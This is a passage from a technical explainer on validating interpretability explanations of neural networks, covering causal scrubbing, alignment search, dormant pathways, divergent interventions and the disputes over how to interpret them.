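| Input for D | Same value of "$z_1$ or $z_2$ is above 3" as the reference | (1, 9, 2) |
| Input for A | Same value of "$z_1$ is above 3" as the input for D | (2, 8, 5) |
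| Input for B | Same value of "$z_2$ is above 3" as the input for D | (0, 7, 1) |
| Input for C | None | (6, 2, 9) |
| Numbers that A reads | $z_1$ is 2, and the others come from a random input | (2, 4, 0) |
| Numbers that B reads | $z_2$ is 7, and the others come from a random input | (3, 7, 8) |

The experimenter runs A on (2, 4, 0), B on (3, 7, 8) and C on (6, 2, 9), then passes the three activations to D. The experimenter compares D's answer with the reference input's label and uses nothing else from that input. If the hypothesis is right, D should still answer "true", because B's number is above 3.

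Each pick has to match the one before it, but that earlier pick may differ from the reference in some respects. Both conditions hold for (5, 6, 7), but only one holds in the scrubbed run, so the run tests the claim that D carries only whether at least one condition holds. If D were more confident when both numbers are above 3, the swap would lower its confidence and raise the loss on this run.

When a component feeds two others, each of those two gets its own copy of the component, computed from separately chosen inputs. In effect, the experimenter unfolds the network into a tree with one copy of the input for every path to the output. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis, so detailed hypotheses can take a lot of compute to test.

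Researchers can also rewrite $G$ before the run, as long as the new graph computes the same function. Suppose someone thinks that a formula $\varphi(x)$ captures everything useful in a component's activation $a(x)$. They can write the activation as

$$a(x) = \varphi(x) + \big(a(x) - \varphi(x)\big)$$

and claim that the second term doesn't matter. Scrubbing then takes that term from a random input. If the formula is a poor fit, the discarded term will contain something the network needs, and performance will fall.

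### Why these inputs

The hypothesis allows any way of choosing inputs that gives every node of the high-level model the same combinations of values, in the same proportions, as it receives on ordinary data. For example, if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both above 3 in 40% of the data, D's node must receive "true, true" in 40% of scrubbed runs. Chan and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to choose inputs that meet this condition, scrubbing has the highest entropy, a measure of randomness.

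The proof works backwards from the output, like the algorithm. Replacing an input with a random member of its own group doesn't change how common each group is, so the input chosen for each node still follows the data distribution. Once a node's value is fixed, the choices upstream of it are independent of the rest of the run, so any correlation that the hypothesis doesn't include disappears.

The hypothesis determines how demanding the test is, so a good score is impressive only if the hypothesis allowed a lot of scrambling. A hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters allows no swaps, so the network performs exactly as before. At the other extreme, if the hypothesis is that nothing matters, any swap is allowed and the outputs become unrelated to the labels.

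Unlike most interchange interventions, causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the output unchanged, and it never uses the high-level model to predict an output. As a result, each method accepts some explanations that the other rejects. Causal scrubbing accepts the empty claim that everything matters, but it can also give two components different versions of the activation they both read. An ordinary interchange intervention can't do this because it sets each activation once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists both methods as popular ways to check causal claims about circuits.

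If one explanation allows a swap and its rival forbids it, that swap is a natural candidate for a separating test. In the earlier logic example, the explanation that a site carries $o_1 \land o_2$ allows a swap between (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), but its rival forbids it. With (0, 0, 1) as the base, this swap is one of the 20 pairs on which the two explanations conflict.

### Percentage of loss recovered

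Chan and colleagues summarise the result with a percentage. Let $L_{\text{model}}$ be the network's ordinary average loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ its average loss after scrubbing, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ its loss when the labels are randomly shuffled among the inputs. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = 100\% \times \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

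A score of 100% means scrubbing did no damage on average, and 0% means it did as much damage as shuffling the labels. The score can be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't a true fraction.

### Testing a bracket checker

The first test used a small transformer (the type of network that most language models use) that decided whether a string of up to 40 brackets was balanced. It had three layers with two attention heads each and classified 99.99% of random strings correctly.

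Chan and colleagues thought the network made two checks. The count check tests whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting check reads the string from right to left and fails if opening brackets ever outnumber closing ones. Two heads supposedly carry the result of the count check to the output, and a third carries the result of the nesting check.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered |
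| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Two heads carry the count check and one carries the nesting check | 0.52 | 88% |
| 2. As 1, but the count check also requires the first bracket to be an opening one | 0.30 | 93% |
| 3. As 2, with an account of where the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
| 4. As 2, with a position-by-position account of the nesting check | 0.97 | 77% |
| 5. As 4, with a more accurate account of what the network measures at each position | 0.68 | 84% |
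| 6. Hypotheses 3 and 5 together | 1.22 | 72% |

The string ")(()" has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but can't be balanced, since it starts with a closing one. Hypothesis 1 allows swapping a count head's activation on a balanced string for its activation on ")(()", but hypothesis 2 doesn't. Ruling out such swaps cut the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65, which is good evidence that these heads respond to the first bracket.

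However, the researchers had already noticed the problem in plots of the heads' outputs. Hypothesis 1's score of 88% gave little reason to look for a missing condition. The two versions of the count check agree on most strings, so even the slightly wrong one scored well.

Under hypothesis 3, which scored 88%, the count heads rely on a signal that an earlier head leaves at the first bracket. When the researchers replaced that head's output with its output on random strings, the score was still 84%. The evidence for this step is therefore the four-point difference.

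High scores are easy to get on this scale. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.573. It would recover 87%, more than the 72% for the most detailed hypothesis. The method's designers reply that the network is very confident, so its errors after scrubbing add a lot to the loss, and that adjusting its confidence would probably help a lot. Their reply has some support, because the scrubbed network got 82% of strings right, while always answering "unbalanced" would get 74%. The hypothesis captures something real, but a score of 72% doesn't mean that it explains 72% of the network.

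### Testing induction heads

The second test used a two-layer language model made only of attention heads, with eight in each layer. Some of these heads perform induction: they continue a sequence the way it continued earlier in the text. For instance, after reading "Mr. Dursley", the model can complete "Mrs. Durs" with "ley".

In the standard explanation, a head in the first layer records at each position which token came before, so the position of "ley" stores the information that "urs" preceded it. When "urs" appears again, an induction head in the second layer compares a query for positions preceded by "urs" with the key at each position. The key at "ley" matches, so the head copies the value from that position and predicts "ley". A hypothesis has to specify where the queries, keys and values get their information.

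Here the researchers compared scrubbing with a different baseline. The model's loss was 0.160 on text where induction is likely to help, and 0.213 when the induction heads received unrelated text. The percentages below are shares of this 0.053 gap, so they can't be compared with the bracket results.

| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
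| 1. Standard explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 2. Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 3. As 2, but queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 4. As 3, but leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 5. As 3, but for queries, treats three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

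To reduce noise in these comparisons, the researchers paired each text with the same replacement text in every experiment. Scrubbing the queries, keys and values separately showed where the standard explanation was weakest. The low score for queries eventually led the researchers to three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token.

Hypothesis 4 has the highest score, but the researchers preferred hypothesis 5. Hypothesis 4 leaves heads unscrubbed, which avoids explaining them, whereas hypothesis 5 makes a claim about what they contribute. Ranking by score alone would have favored the vaguer hypothesis.

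One of the method's designers later admitted not knowing what partial scores like these mean, and said the results had helped persuade the group to give up interpretability research. Causal scrubbing is still a hard standard to meet. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained to have few connections, which should make them easier to explain. The paper draws heavily on causal scrubbing, but its circuits are not fully faithful by that standard. It tests them instead with mean ablation, which replaces activations with their averages, because even part of the scrubbing test proved much harder to pass.

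### How a false hypothesis can score well

Scrubbing sometimes improves a network's measured performance when the hypothesis leaves out a correlation. A hypothesis can therefore preserve performance even though it leaves out something important. Chan and colleagues' online appendix, *Causal scrubbing*, contains a guessing game in which leaving out a correlation improves performance.

The model receives a number and has to guess the last bit of its hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model has no idea how to compute. It can answer 0, 1 or "I don't know". Half the rounds are EASY and half are HARD:

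| Mode | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The best strategy is to guess in EASY rounds, for an average of 0.5, and say "I don't know" in HARD rounds, for 0. The model does this and averages 0.25 overall.

Now consider a false hypothesis, that the model outputs its guess in EASY rounds and the correct answer in HARD rounds. Scrubbing replaces each input with a random one for which the hypothesis gives the same output:

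- In a HARD round whose correct answer is 1, half the replacements are other HARD inputs, and the model says "I don't know". The other half are EASY inputs on which it guesses 1, which is correct for the original round. The average is (0 + 10)/2 = 5.
- In an EASY round where the model guesses 1, half the replacements are EASY inputs with the same guess, which earn 0.5 on average. The other half are HARD inputs, which earn 0. The average is 0.25.

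The overall average rises to (5 + 0.25)/2 = 2.625, more than ten times the model's real score. Under the hypothesis, the choice of replacements depends on the correct answers, so the model appears to have information that it lacks.

A jump this large would make a careful researcher suspicious, since a true hypothesis should leave the score unchanged. The more serious danger is a hypothesis with one error that inflates the score and another that lowers it by omitting an important mechanism, so that the result stays close to the original.

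### When errors cancel

Causal scrubbing often worked well when other researchers tested it on small hand-built computations, whose correct explanations they knew in advance. In one test, the computation added four digits from left to right, and the researchers scored hypotheses for all 24 orders. The correct order had a loss of 0, as did the harmless variant that swaps the first two digits. Loss tended to rise as hypotheses got more of the order wrong. For comparison, shuffled labels gave a loss of 68.2.

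In another test, the computation checked whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ for positive numbers, and the hypothesis was that it checked whether $x_0 > x_1$. The hypothesis had a loss of 0 because the two checks give the same result for all positive numbers and the hypothesis treated the whole computation as a single node. Scrubbing can distinguish mergesort from bubble sort only if the hypothesis gives the intermediate steps their own nodes.

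The more worrying failure involved a hypothesis about the wrong function. The computation added up a list of numbers whose last entry was always +1 or −1, but it also added 2 by mistake, so its answer was always too high by 2. The false hypothesis was that the last entry didn't matter. Scrubbing therefore took the last entry from a random input:

| True last entry | Entry after scrubbing | Share of runs | Original error | Scrubbed error |
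| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |

The average error is 2 both before and after scrubbing, and 6 when the labels are shuffled, so the false hypothesis recovers exactly 100% of the loss. Scrubbing happens to correct the computation's mistake on a quarter of the runs and doubles it on another quarter.

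Cancellation like this can happen only if the network makes mistakes. If it had made none, changing the last entry could only have increased the error. The bracket checker was almost perfect on its data, so cancellation is a less likely explanation of its scores, but language models always have some loss. Checking inputs one at a time also reveals the cancellation, because the error changed on half of them.

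### Letting an opponent add to the hypothesis

The appendix proposes a fix for cases like the guessing game. After someone offers a hypothesis, an opponent adds more structure to it. The researchers then scrub again with the combined hypothesis, called the join, which allows a swap only if both sides allow it. If the score changes a lot, the original hypothesis omitted something that matters. If no opponent can change the score much, the hypothesis is more credible.

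In the guessing game, the opponent only has to point out that the model's output depends on the mode. The join then allows swaps only between inputs in the same mode. HARD inputs again score 0 and EASY inputs again score 0.5, so the average falls from 2.625 to 0.25.

The bracket checker shows why the researchers needed an adversarial version. Hypothesis 4 recovered 77%. When they made it more specific by splitting each position's input to the nesting head into parts and scrubbing each part separately, the score rose to 84%. They doubted that the improvement was genuine. Drawing many parts independently had probably diluted signals that were hurting the original version, just as averaging two independent measurements reduces noise. The more specific hypothesis also allowed the parts to be drawn together, so an opponent could require that and bring the score back to 77%.

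A researcher can test two rival explanations, A and B, against each other by scrubbing the network under A and then under the join of A and B. If A is right, the swaps it allows are already harmless, so adding B's distinctions should not change the score. If the score does change, B captures something that A leaves out.

### How severe the opponent should be

An ordinary scrubbed run draws at random from all permitted swaps. The researcher could instead look for the permitted swaps that give the worst result, and there are several ways to define the worst. In the guessing game, with the false hypothesis, they give quite different scores:

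| Swaps | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 |
| Full set, drawn at random | 2.625 |
| Worst set that an opponent can produce by adding distinctions | 0.25 |
| One worst replacement for all inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent | 0 |
| Worst replacement for each input separately | −0.25 |

The third row is the join. Swaps between modes raise the score more in HARD rounds than they lower it in EASY ones, so an opponent who wants a low score can do no better than to forbid all such swaps. In the fourth row, the experimenter replaces every input with a HARD one, and the model always says "I don't know". In the last row, the experimenter checks the guess in each EASY round, replaces it with "I don't know" if it is correct, and keeps it if it is incorrect.

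Harsher scoring catches more errors. For example, the join can't expose the false hypothesis about the last entry, because scrubbing keeps the overall share of +1s and −1s the same no matter how the opponent divides up the inputs, so the gains and losses still cancel. Replacing every last entry with +1 exposes it, because the average error rises from 2 to 3.

But a test can also be too harsh. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a language model's weights into small parts and tests the division with adversarially chosen ablations. Suppose 100 parts are irrelevant to an input, and each adds a random error of +0.1 or −0.1 to the output. The errors mostly cancel. An adversary that can choose separately for each input will remove only the parts with negative errors, about 50, and shift the output by about 5. Even a good explanation would fail this test. In the paper, the adversary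 must therefore make the same ablations for a whole batch of inputs, so it has to find a systematic flaw.

This seems a sensible compromise for causal scrubbing too. The fourth row of the table has a similar restriction, since the experimenter must use the same replacement for every input in a group.

Searching for bad cases can also distort a reported average. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) asks researchers to state which distribution of interventions a score averages over. They can then sample suspected failures more often, as long as they weight each result to correct for this. If half the samples come from the stated distribution and half from the search for failures, no weight needs to exceed 2. Asiaee also provides error bounds that remain valid when researchers check results repeatedly and stop early. These bounds apply to the average, so an explanation can have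 a good certified score despite a rare, serious failure.

### Incompatible rewrites

The adversarial version has a gap that its designers haven't been able to close. Each side can rewrite the network's graph as long as it computes the same function, and the two rewrites may be incompatible. Suppose one side writes a step as $(o_1 \land o_2) \lor o_3$ and the opponent writes it as $(o_1 \lor o_3) \land (o_2 \lor o_3)$. Only the first graph has a node for $o_1 \land o_2$, so it's unclear which swaps count as ones "both sides allow".

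*Causal scrubbing* calls this a serious problem because rewriting is so useful in practice. The Alignment Research Center, whose ideas inspired the adversarial version, had worked on it for some time without solving it. The problem matters especially for rival explanations, which often divide the same computation in different ways.

Causal scrubbing's designers had hoped it could work like a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. They now think that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation, and that the task is probably NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general method. This is a guess they have not proved. They consider support for an explanation always provisional, because someone may later raise a consideration that overturns it.

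### Loss or outputs

The last choice is what to measure. Chan and colleagues compare average losses, but a researcher could directly compare the network's outputs before and after scrubbing.

Scrubbing can change the function a network computes without changing its average loss, as a reader pointed out in an objection published with the appendix. Suppose a network has learned to output $\sin x$, and a researcher evaluates it on data where the correct answer is always 0. If scrubbing turned the output into $\cos x$, the average squared error over a full cycle would still be 1/2, so the hypothesis would recover 100% of the loss.

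The reply was that the researcher had measured the wrong thing, and that someone who wants to explain why the network outputs $\sin x$ should measure the distance from $\sin x$. Matching outputs also don't guarantee a correct explanation. If a network computes $\sin x + \sin x - \sin x$, a hypothesis with only one of the positive terms matches its output perfectly but misses the other two components. GPT-2's indirect-object circuit has a similar structure, with some heads that counteract others.

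Chan and colleagues use the loss mainly because a network's outputs are noisy. Outputs vary in ways unrelated to the network's performance, and comparing them would require an explanation to account for all of this variation. Even a network with random weights, which does nothing interesting, would need a detailed explanation.

Critics respond that what looks like noise on one set of inputs may be a mechanism that matters on another. A leftover memorised rule might not affect the average loss in testing but still cause errors on new data. An explanation that omits the rule would then give false reassurance.

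The better measure depends on the claim. Average loss is a reasonable choice for explaining why a network performs well on a particular dataset. For rival explanations of how it computes its answers, the critics have the stronger case, because two algorithms can easily have the same average loss. Comparing outputs input by input would have caught both the $\cos x$ example and the mistake about the last entry. Researchers can calculate both measures from the same runs. If a hypothesis does well on one and badly on the other, they have probably fitted it to the measure they were using.

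## When a difference comes from the test and not the network

A researcher can also fit an explanation to the test itself by choosing how to align the explanation's variables with the network and which changes to the activations to permit. A researcher with too much freedom over the alignment can make almost any explanation pass the test. If the permitted changes are too broad, the experiment can also produce behaviour that the network never shows outside the test.

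### Any algorithm fits if the alignment is free

Researchers often learn an alignment from data. They pass a layer's activations through a reversible function, swap some of the resulting numbers between two runs, and apply the function in reverse to get activations that the network can go on processing. In distributed alignment search the function is a rotation, which is linear, but the theory of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any reversible function, they can align every algorithm for a task perfectly with every network that performs the task. The proof needs five assumptions:

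- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs give a layer the same activations, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
- The network is large enough to place the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

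Sutter and colleagues consider these reasonable for language models, though they acknowledge that the second and third can fail in some settings.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. A layer's activations identify the input, so they also determine the value that any variable of the algorithm should have. The function can store that value in one number and the remaining information in the others. After a swap, the value and the remaining information come from different inputs, and often no single input would produce the combination. The reverse function can map such a combination to any unused activations, so it is defined to map it to ones from which the rest of the network produces the answer that the algorithm predicts. Enough unused activations always exist, because the combinations are countable and the possible activations form a continuum.

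Take the earlier dispute over a site that holds $o_1 \land o_2$ according to A and $o_1 \lor o_3$ according to B. For the base (0, 0, 1) and the source (0, 0, 0), A predicts an output of 1 after the swap and B predicts 0. At a fixed site, only one of them can be right. Now let each side fit its own function:

- A's variable is 0 for both inputs, so the swap leaves the activations as they were and the output stays at 1.
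- B's variable changes from 1 to 0, while the record still holds (0, 0, 1). No input has this combination, so B's function can turn it into activations from which the network outputs 0.

Both predictions come true because the two sides made different physical changes to the network, so the explanations were never tested against each other. A defender who may refit the alignment after each failure can always make the prediction come true this way, provided the explanation gives the right outputs on ordinary inputs. No intervention will then separate that explanation from a rival whose defender has the same freedom.

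### Aligning an algorithm with an untrained network

The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but not that anyone can find it. To see how hard it is to find one, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as alignments for Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They tested a simple account of the indirect-object task, in which one variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named.

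Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn this task. Yet the alignments reached near-perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. These untrained models couldn't do the task, so they don't even meet the theorem's last assumption. The high IIA must have come largely from the alignments.

They also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer alignment had near-perfect IIA from the start of training. The IIA of linear alignments rose roughly in line with the model's performance and approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

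A flexible alignment can also remove evidence about where variables are located in a network. In a small network trained on the shape-matching task, linear alignments scored much worse in the third layer than in the first two, which suggests the match variables are easiest to find early on. Non-linear alignments scored almost perfectly in all three layers. They also scored above 80% on the same network with random weights.

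The exception was the explanation that the network first copies the first object. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of alignment. Further experiments suggested that the reversible network was too small to learn the required function. So in practice, even a flexible alignment doesn't give every explanation a high IIA, but the explanations that still score low may just be harder to fit.

The "non-linear representation dilemma" is that linear alignments may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, while unrestricted alignments can find almost any variable in almost any network. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex an alignment should be.

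### What the remedies assume

Allowing only linear alignments rules out the construction in the proof, but assumes that the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, cite small recurrent networks that violate this assumption, but knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly. (Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a circle lies in a plane, which a linear alignment can pick out.) Linear alignments can also be too flexible. Sutter and colleagues found some whose IIA was higher than the network's accuracy, which suggests that these alignments had learned part of the task.

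Another remedy is to fit the alignment on one set of pairs and freeze it before running the separating tests. This assumes that the network encodes the variable in the same way for the new inputs. If the frozen alignment fails, a defender of the explanation can fit another. But the alignment is part of the explanation, so a new alignment makes a new explanation, which needs new test pairs.

Testing on held-out pairs shows whether an alignment has memorised its training data, as long as those pairs differ from the training pairs in the right way. On the indirect-object task, the non-linear alignments did well on held-out sentences that reused names from training, but had low IIA when the training and test sentences had no names in common.

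Geiger and colleagues reply to the theorem by separating implementation from explanation. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that one can align with it, because the alignment gives control over the network's behaviour. But people usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do on new inputs or after further training, and most of the alignments the theorem allows would not help with that.

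One of their examples is a circuit for the shape-matching task. It computes $d_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $d_2$, the final answer, directly from all four shapes. It never compares the second pair separately. But if we define $b_2$ to be 1 when $d_1$ and $d_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise, then $b_2$ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. The experimenter can change $b_2$ while keeping $d_1$ fixed by flipping $d_2$, and the answer changes just as it would in a system that compares each pair and then compares the results.

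Whether the second comparison actually happens matters when the task changes. A child who compares each pair separately, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, should be able to handle pairs of arrows without relearning the whole task. We don't have the same reason to expect this of a circuit that goes straight to the final answer.

This is a good account of why some alignments explain more than others. Even on this account, a perfect IIA with an unrestricted alignment is no reason to prefer one explanation to another. Evidence for choosing between them has to come from predictions about inputs not used to fit the alignment.

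### Dormant pathways

Fixing a linear alignment still leaves the choice of interventions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show the problem with a network of three hidden neurons. It takes a number $x$, sets the neurons to $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs

$$y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

so the output is always $x$. The network ignores $h_1$, which is "disconnected". It would respond to $h_2$, but $h_2$ is 0 for every input, so it is "dormant". The signal travels through $h_3$.

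Let the base be 1 and the source 5. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) in the base run and (5, 0, 5) in the source run. The experimenter can copy a single neuron, or copy the position along a direction that mixes neurons:

| Copied from the source | Hidden activations after the swap | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
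| Direction (1, −1, 0) | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| All three neurons | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

In the fourth row, the two runs differ by 4 in $h_1$ and by 0 in $h_2$. Copying along the direction (1, 1, 0) splits the difference in $h_1$ equally between the two neurons, adding 2 to each. The change in $h_1$ doesn't affect the output, but the change in $h_2$ adds 4 to it. Copying this direction therefore works as well as copying $h_3$, although neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ affects the output when copied alone. Someone who judged by IIA would conclude that the mixed direction carries $x$.

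Makelov and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in GPT-2 small. They looked for the signal that tells the model which of two names to avoid in the indirect-object task, and tried two places in layer 8. One was a block of 3,072 neurons that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. The next set of weights compresses these neurons into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the block's dimensions are disconnected. The other place was the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured how much of the correct name's lead each swap removed, where anything above 100% puts the other name ahead on average:

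| Copied from the source | Neuron block | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| One learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Copying the whole neuron block slightly helps the correct name, yet copying one direction within it removes almost half of that name's lead. Most of that effect disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed, as the dormant-pathway account predicts. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part makes little difference. Makelov and colleagues regard the neuron-block direction as an illusion and the residual-stream direction as a faithful account of where the signal is.

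### The dispute over "illusions"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion" and to the evidence. They point out that nothing in training forces activations to avoid directions that later weights ignore, so even a good direction usually has a part that lies along them. If an effect disappears when that part is removed, this doesn't prove that the explanation is false.

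The example is $h_3$ in the three-neuron network. Only the part of the $h_3$ direction that lies along the output weights, (0, 2, 1), affects the output, and that part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the neuron that everyone agrees carries the signal. But this happens only because the vector is short, and rescaling it to length 1 gives 5. The mixed direction also gives 5 when it is projected and rescaled in the same way, because only one direction affects the output and both vectors reduce to it. The three-neuron network is therefore too small to show whether the check works.

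Wu and colleagues also say that the network supports both accounts. It resembles the formula $x - x + x$, which copies $x$ in two ways. Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the three hidden coordinates can give the mixed direction the role of $h_3$. But they argue that the second account is much less natural in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to combine activations from separate components.

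The strongest criticism is that the GPT-2 effect is small. Copying the direction in the neuron block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream. Wu and colleagues got similar figures, 4% and 70%, and interpreted the 4% as a failure to find anything. They add that measuring an effect as a percentage of the right name's lead can exaggerate small changes. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the swap lowers it to 0.5025, this removes about half the lead without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure in their original paper, arguing that several components often share a signal, so three with this much influence would be enough to change the answer.

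They also reported dormant pathways in factual recall, but they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues rightly object that this shows only that some direction can make the model return the source's answer.

The two groups agree on most of the measurements but disagree about what a successful swap proves. The swap is direct evidence that changing a direction controls the output, and there is nothing illusory about that effect. It is much weaker evidence that the network sends information along that direction in ordinary runs, because in the three-neuron network the swap works only by setting $h_2$ to 2, and $h_2$ is 0 on every input.

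### How often interventions leave the normal range

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured how far three common intervention methods, including a variant of distributed alignment search, move activations from their natural values. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from one another. Even copying a single value from one natural activation into another can produce an unnatural one. If a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

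A departure is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later layers, but it is more serious if it switches on a part of the network that is normally silent. In one of their examples, a network has three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if their total is positive. For natural inputs in class A, the total comes from the first two units. The experimenter takes inputs from class B and adds the average difference between the classes, a standard way to change an input's class. Both of the example's class B inputs are then assigned to A, as the explanation predicts. But for one of them the whole total comes from the third unit, which is silent for every natural input, and the experimenter can't tell this from the output alone.

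A hidden change can also show up later. When Grant and colleagues added a context signal to this network, the same intervention gave class A if the signal was below 0.75 and class C if it was above. Without the intervention, signals below 1 never led to class C. Tests with only signals below 0.75 would have missed the change.

To limit departures from natural activations, Grant and colleagues add a penalty while fitting the alignment. It measures the distance between the activations after a swap and the average natural activations that have the same values of the high-level variables. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced departures without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, the penalty also helped alignments transfer to classes left out of the fitting. However, the explanation under test determines which natural activations count as having "the same values",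 so the penalty would use different targets for two rival explanations. Grant and colleagues warn that smaller departures reduce the risk of hidden pathways but don't eliminate it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use another baseline, the effect of copying the entire state at the same place, which requires no fitting. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the three-neuron network, the sum is exact. $h_3$ and the direction (1, 1, 0) each raise the output by 4, the direction (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4, and copying everything raises it by 4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts' combined effect is in the opposite direction.

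Across six small language models, copying a direction learned by distributed alignment search had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. For one verb in a film review, copying the whole state at layer 10 had 9% of the effect on the answer that changing the entire review had, while copying the learned direction had 86%. Much of the extra effect came from changes in how strongly later positions attended to the altered one.

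The usual training objective is largely responsible, because it keeps rewarding larger effects. Just before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. The typical learned direction there overshot that effect by 64% to 200%, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect instead, the typical error was 3%. Using held-out pairs did not solve this problem, because all pairs shared the overshoot. On new prompts about cities, the directions trained with the usual objective overshot in 223 of the 224 cases where an overshoot was possible.

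By this standard, even the successful direction in GPT-2's residual stream has a somewhat inflated effect, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole state. The larger effect isn't evidence that the direction isolates the signal more cleanly, though it doesn't make the direction wrong.

### Which interventions should count

Allowing only activations that some input produces would rule out useful tests along with misleading ones. In the three-neuron network, this restriction would exclude (3, 2, 1), but it would also exclude (1, 0, 5), the result of copying $h_3$, because $h_1$ and $h_3$ are equal on every input. The only remaining swap would copy all three neurons, so no test could refute the false claim that $h_1$ carries the signal.

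A weaker rule requires only that the copied value come from a real input. Both swaps satisfy it, so it doesn't exclude the dormant pathway. A rule of intermediate strictness would keep each neuron within its usual range. It allows (1, 0, 5) but forbids (3, 2, 1), where $h_2$ is outside its range. This seems the most useful of the three, though it treats individual neurons as the natural units, so rotating the coordinates would change which states it allows.

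Permitting more interventions separates more explanations, but some of the differences will appear only in situations that never arise in ordinary runs. For example, a swap that forces H and K to 0 together separates the gates "not H" and "K and not H" from the XOR circuit. It shows which gate the output neuron implements, but not which one better describes the circuit's ordinary runs. Permitting fewer interventions avoids such irrelevant differences but leaves false explanations undetected, as with $h_1$.

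As with unusual inputs, which interventions count should depend on the claim being tested, and its proponents need to state that claim before the test. A difference that depends on activating normally silent units is weak evidence about how a network normally produces its answers. It is relevant, though, if the claim is about what a component would do under any conditions, or whether someone could steer the network through that component.

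Anyone who reports that a test has separated two explanations should also report the results of these checks:

1. **The same physical change.** Both explanations made predictions about the same swap, with alignments fixed beforehand. If either side refitted its alignment, the test used new pairs.
2. **Equal fitting.** Both alignments came from the same family of functions, with the same training objective and the same number of directions. Otherwise, one explanation may win because its alignment had more freedom.
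3. **An untrained network.** The same fitting procedure scores much lower on a copy of the network with random weights.
4. **New material.** The difference survives with names, templates or contexts that played no part in fitting.
5. **The whole state.** The learned part doesn't have a much larger effect than copying everything at that place. This comparison is fair only when the swap should produce the source's own answer. If the explanation concerns one variable among several, copying everything changes the others too.
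6. **Distance from normal activations.** The report says how far the swap moved the activations and whether it switched on units that are silent in ordinary runs. If the difference disappears when the swap stays closer to the normal range, the claim should cover only the unusual activations.

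## Proving that no separating test remains

When a search finds no separating test, either none exists or the search missed it. Random sampling and gradient ascent can't show which. But if the allowed interventions are few enough, or the explanations simple enough, a program can produce a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed test within a stated limit separates the remaining explanations.

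### Narrowing the candidates

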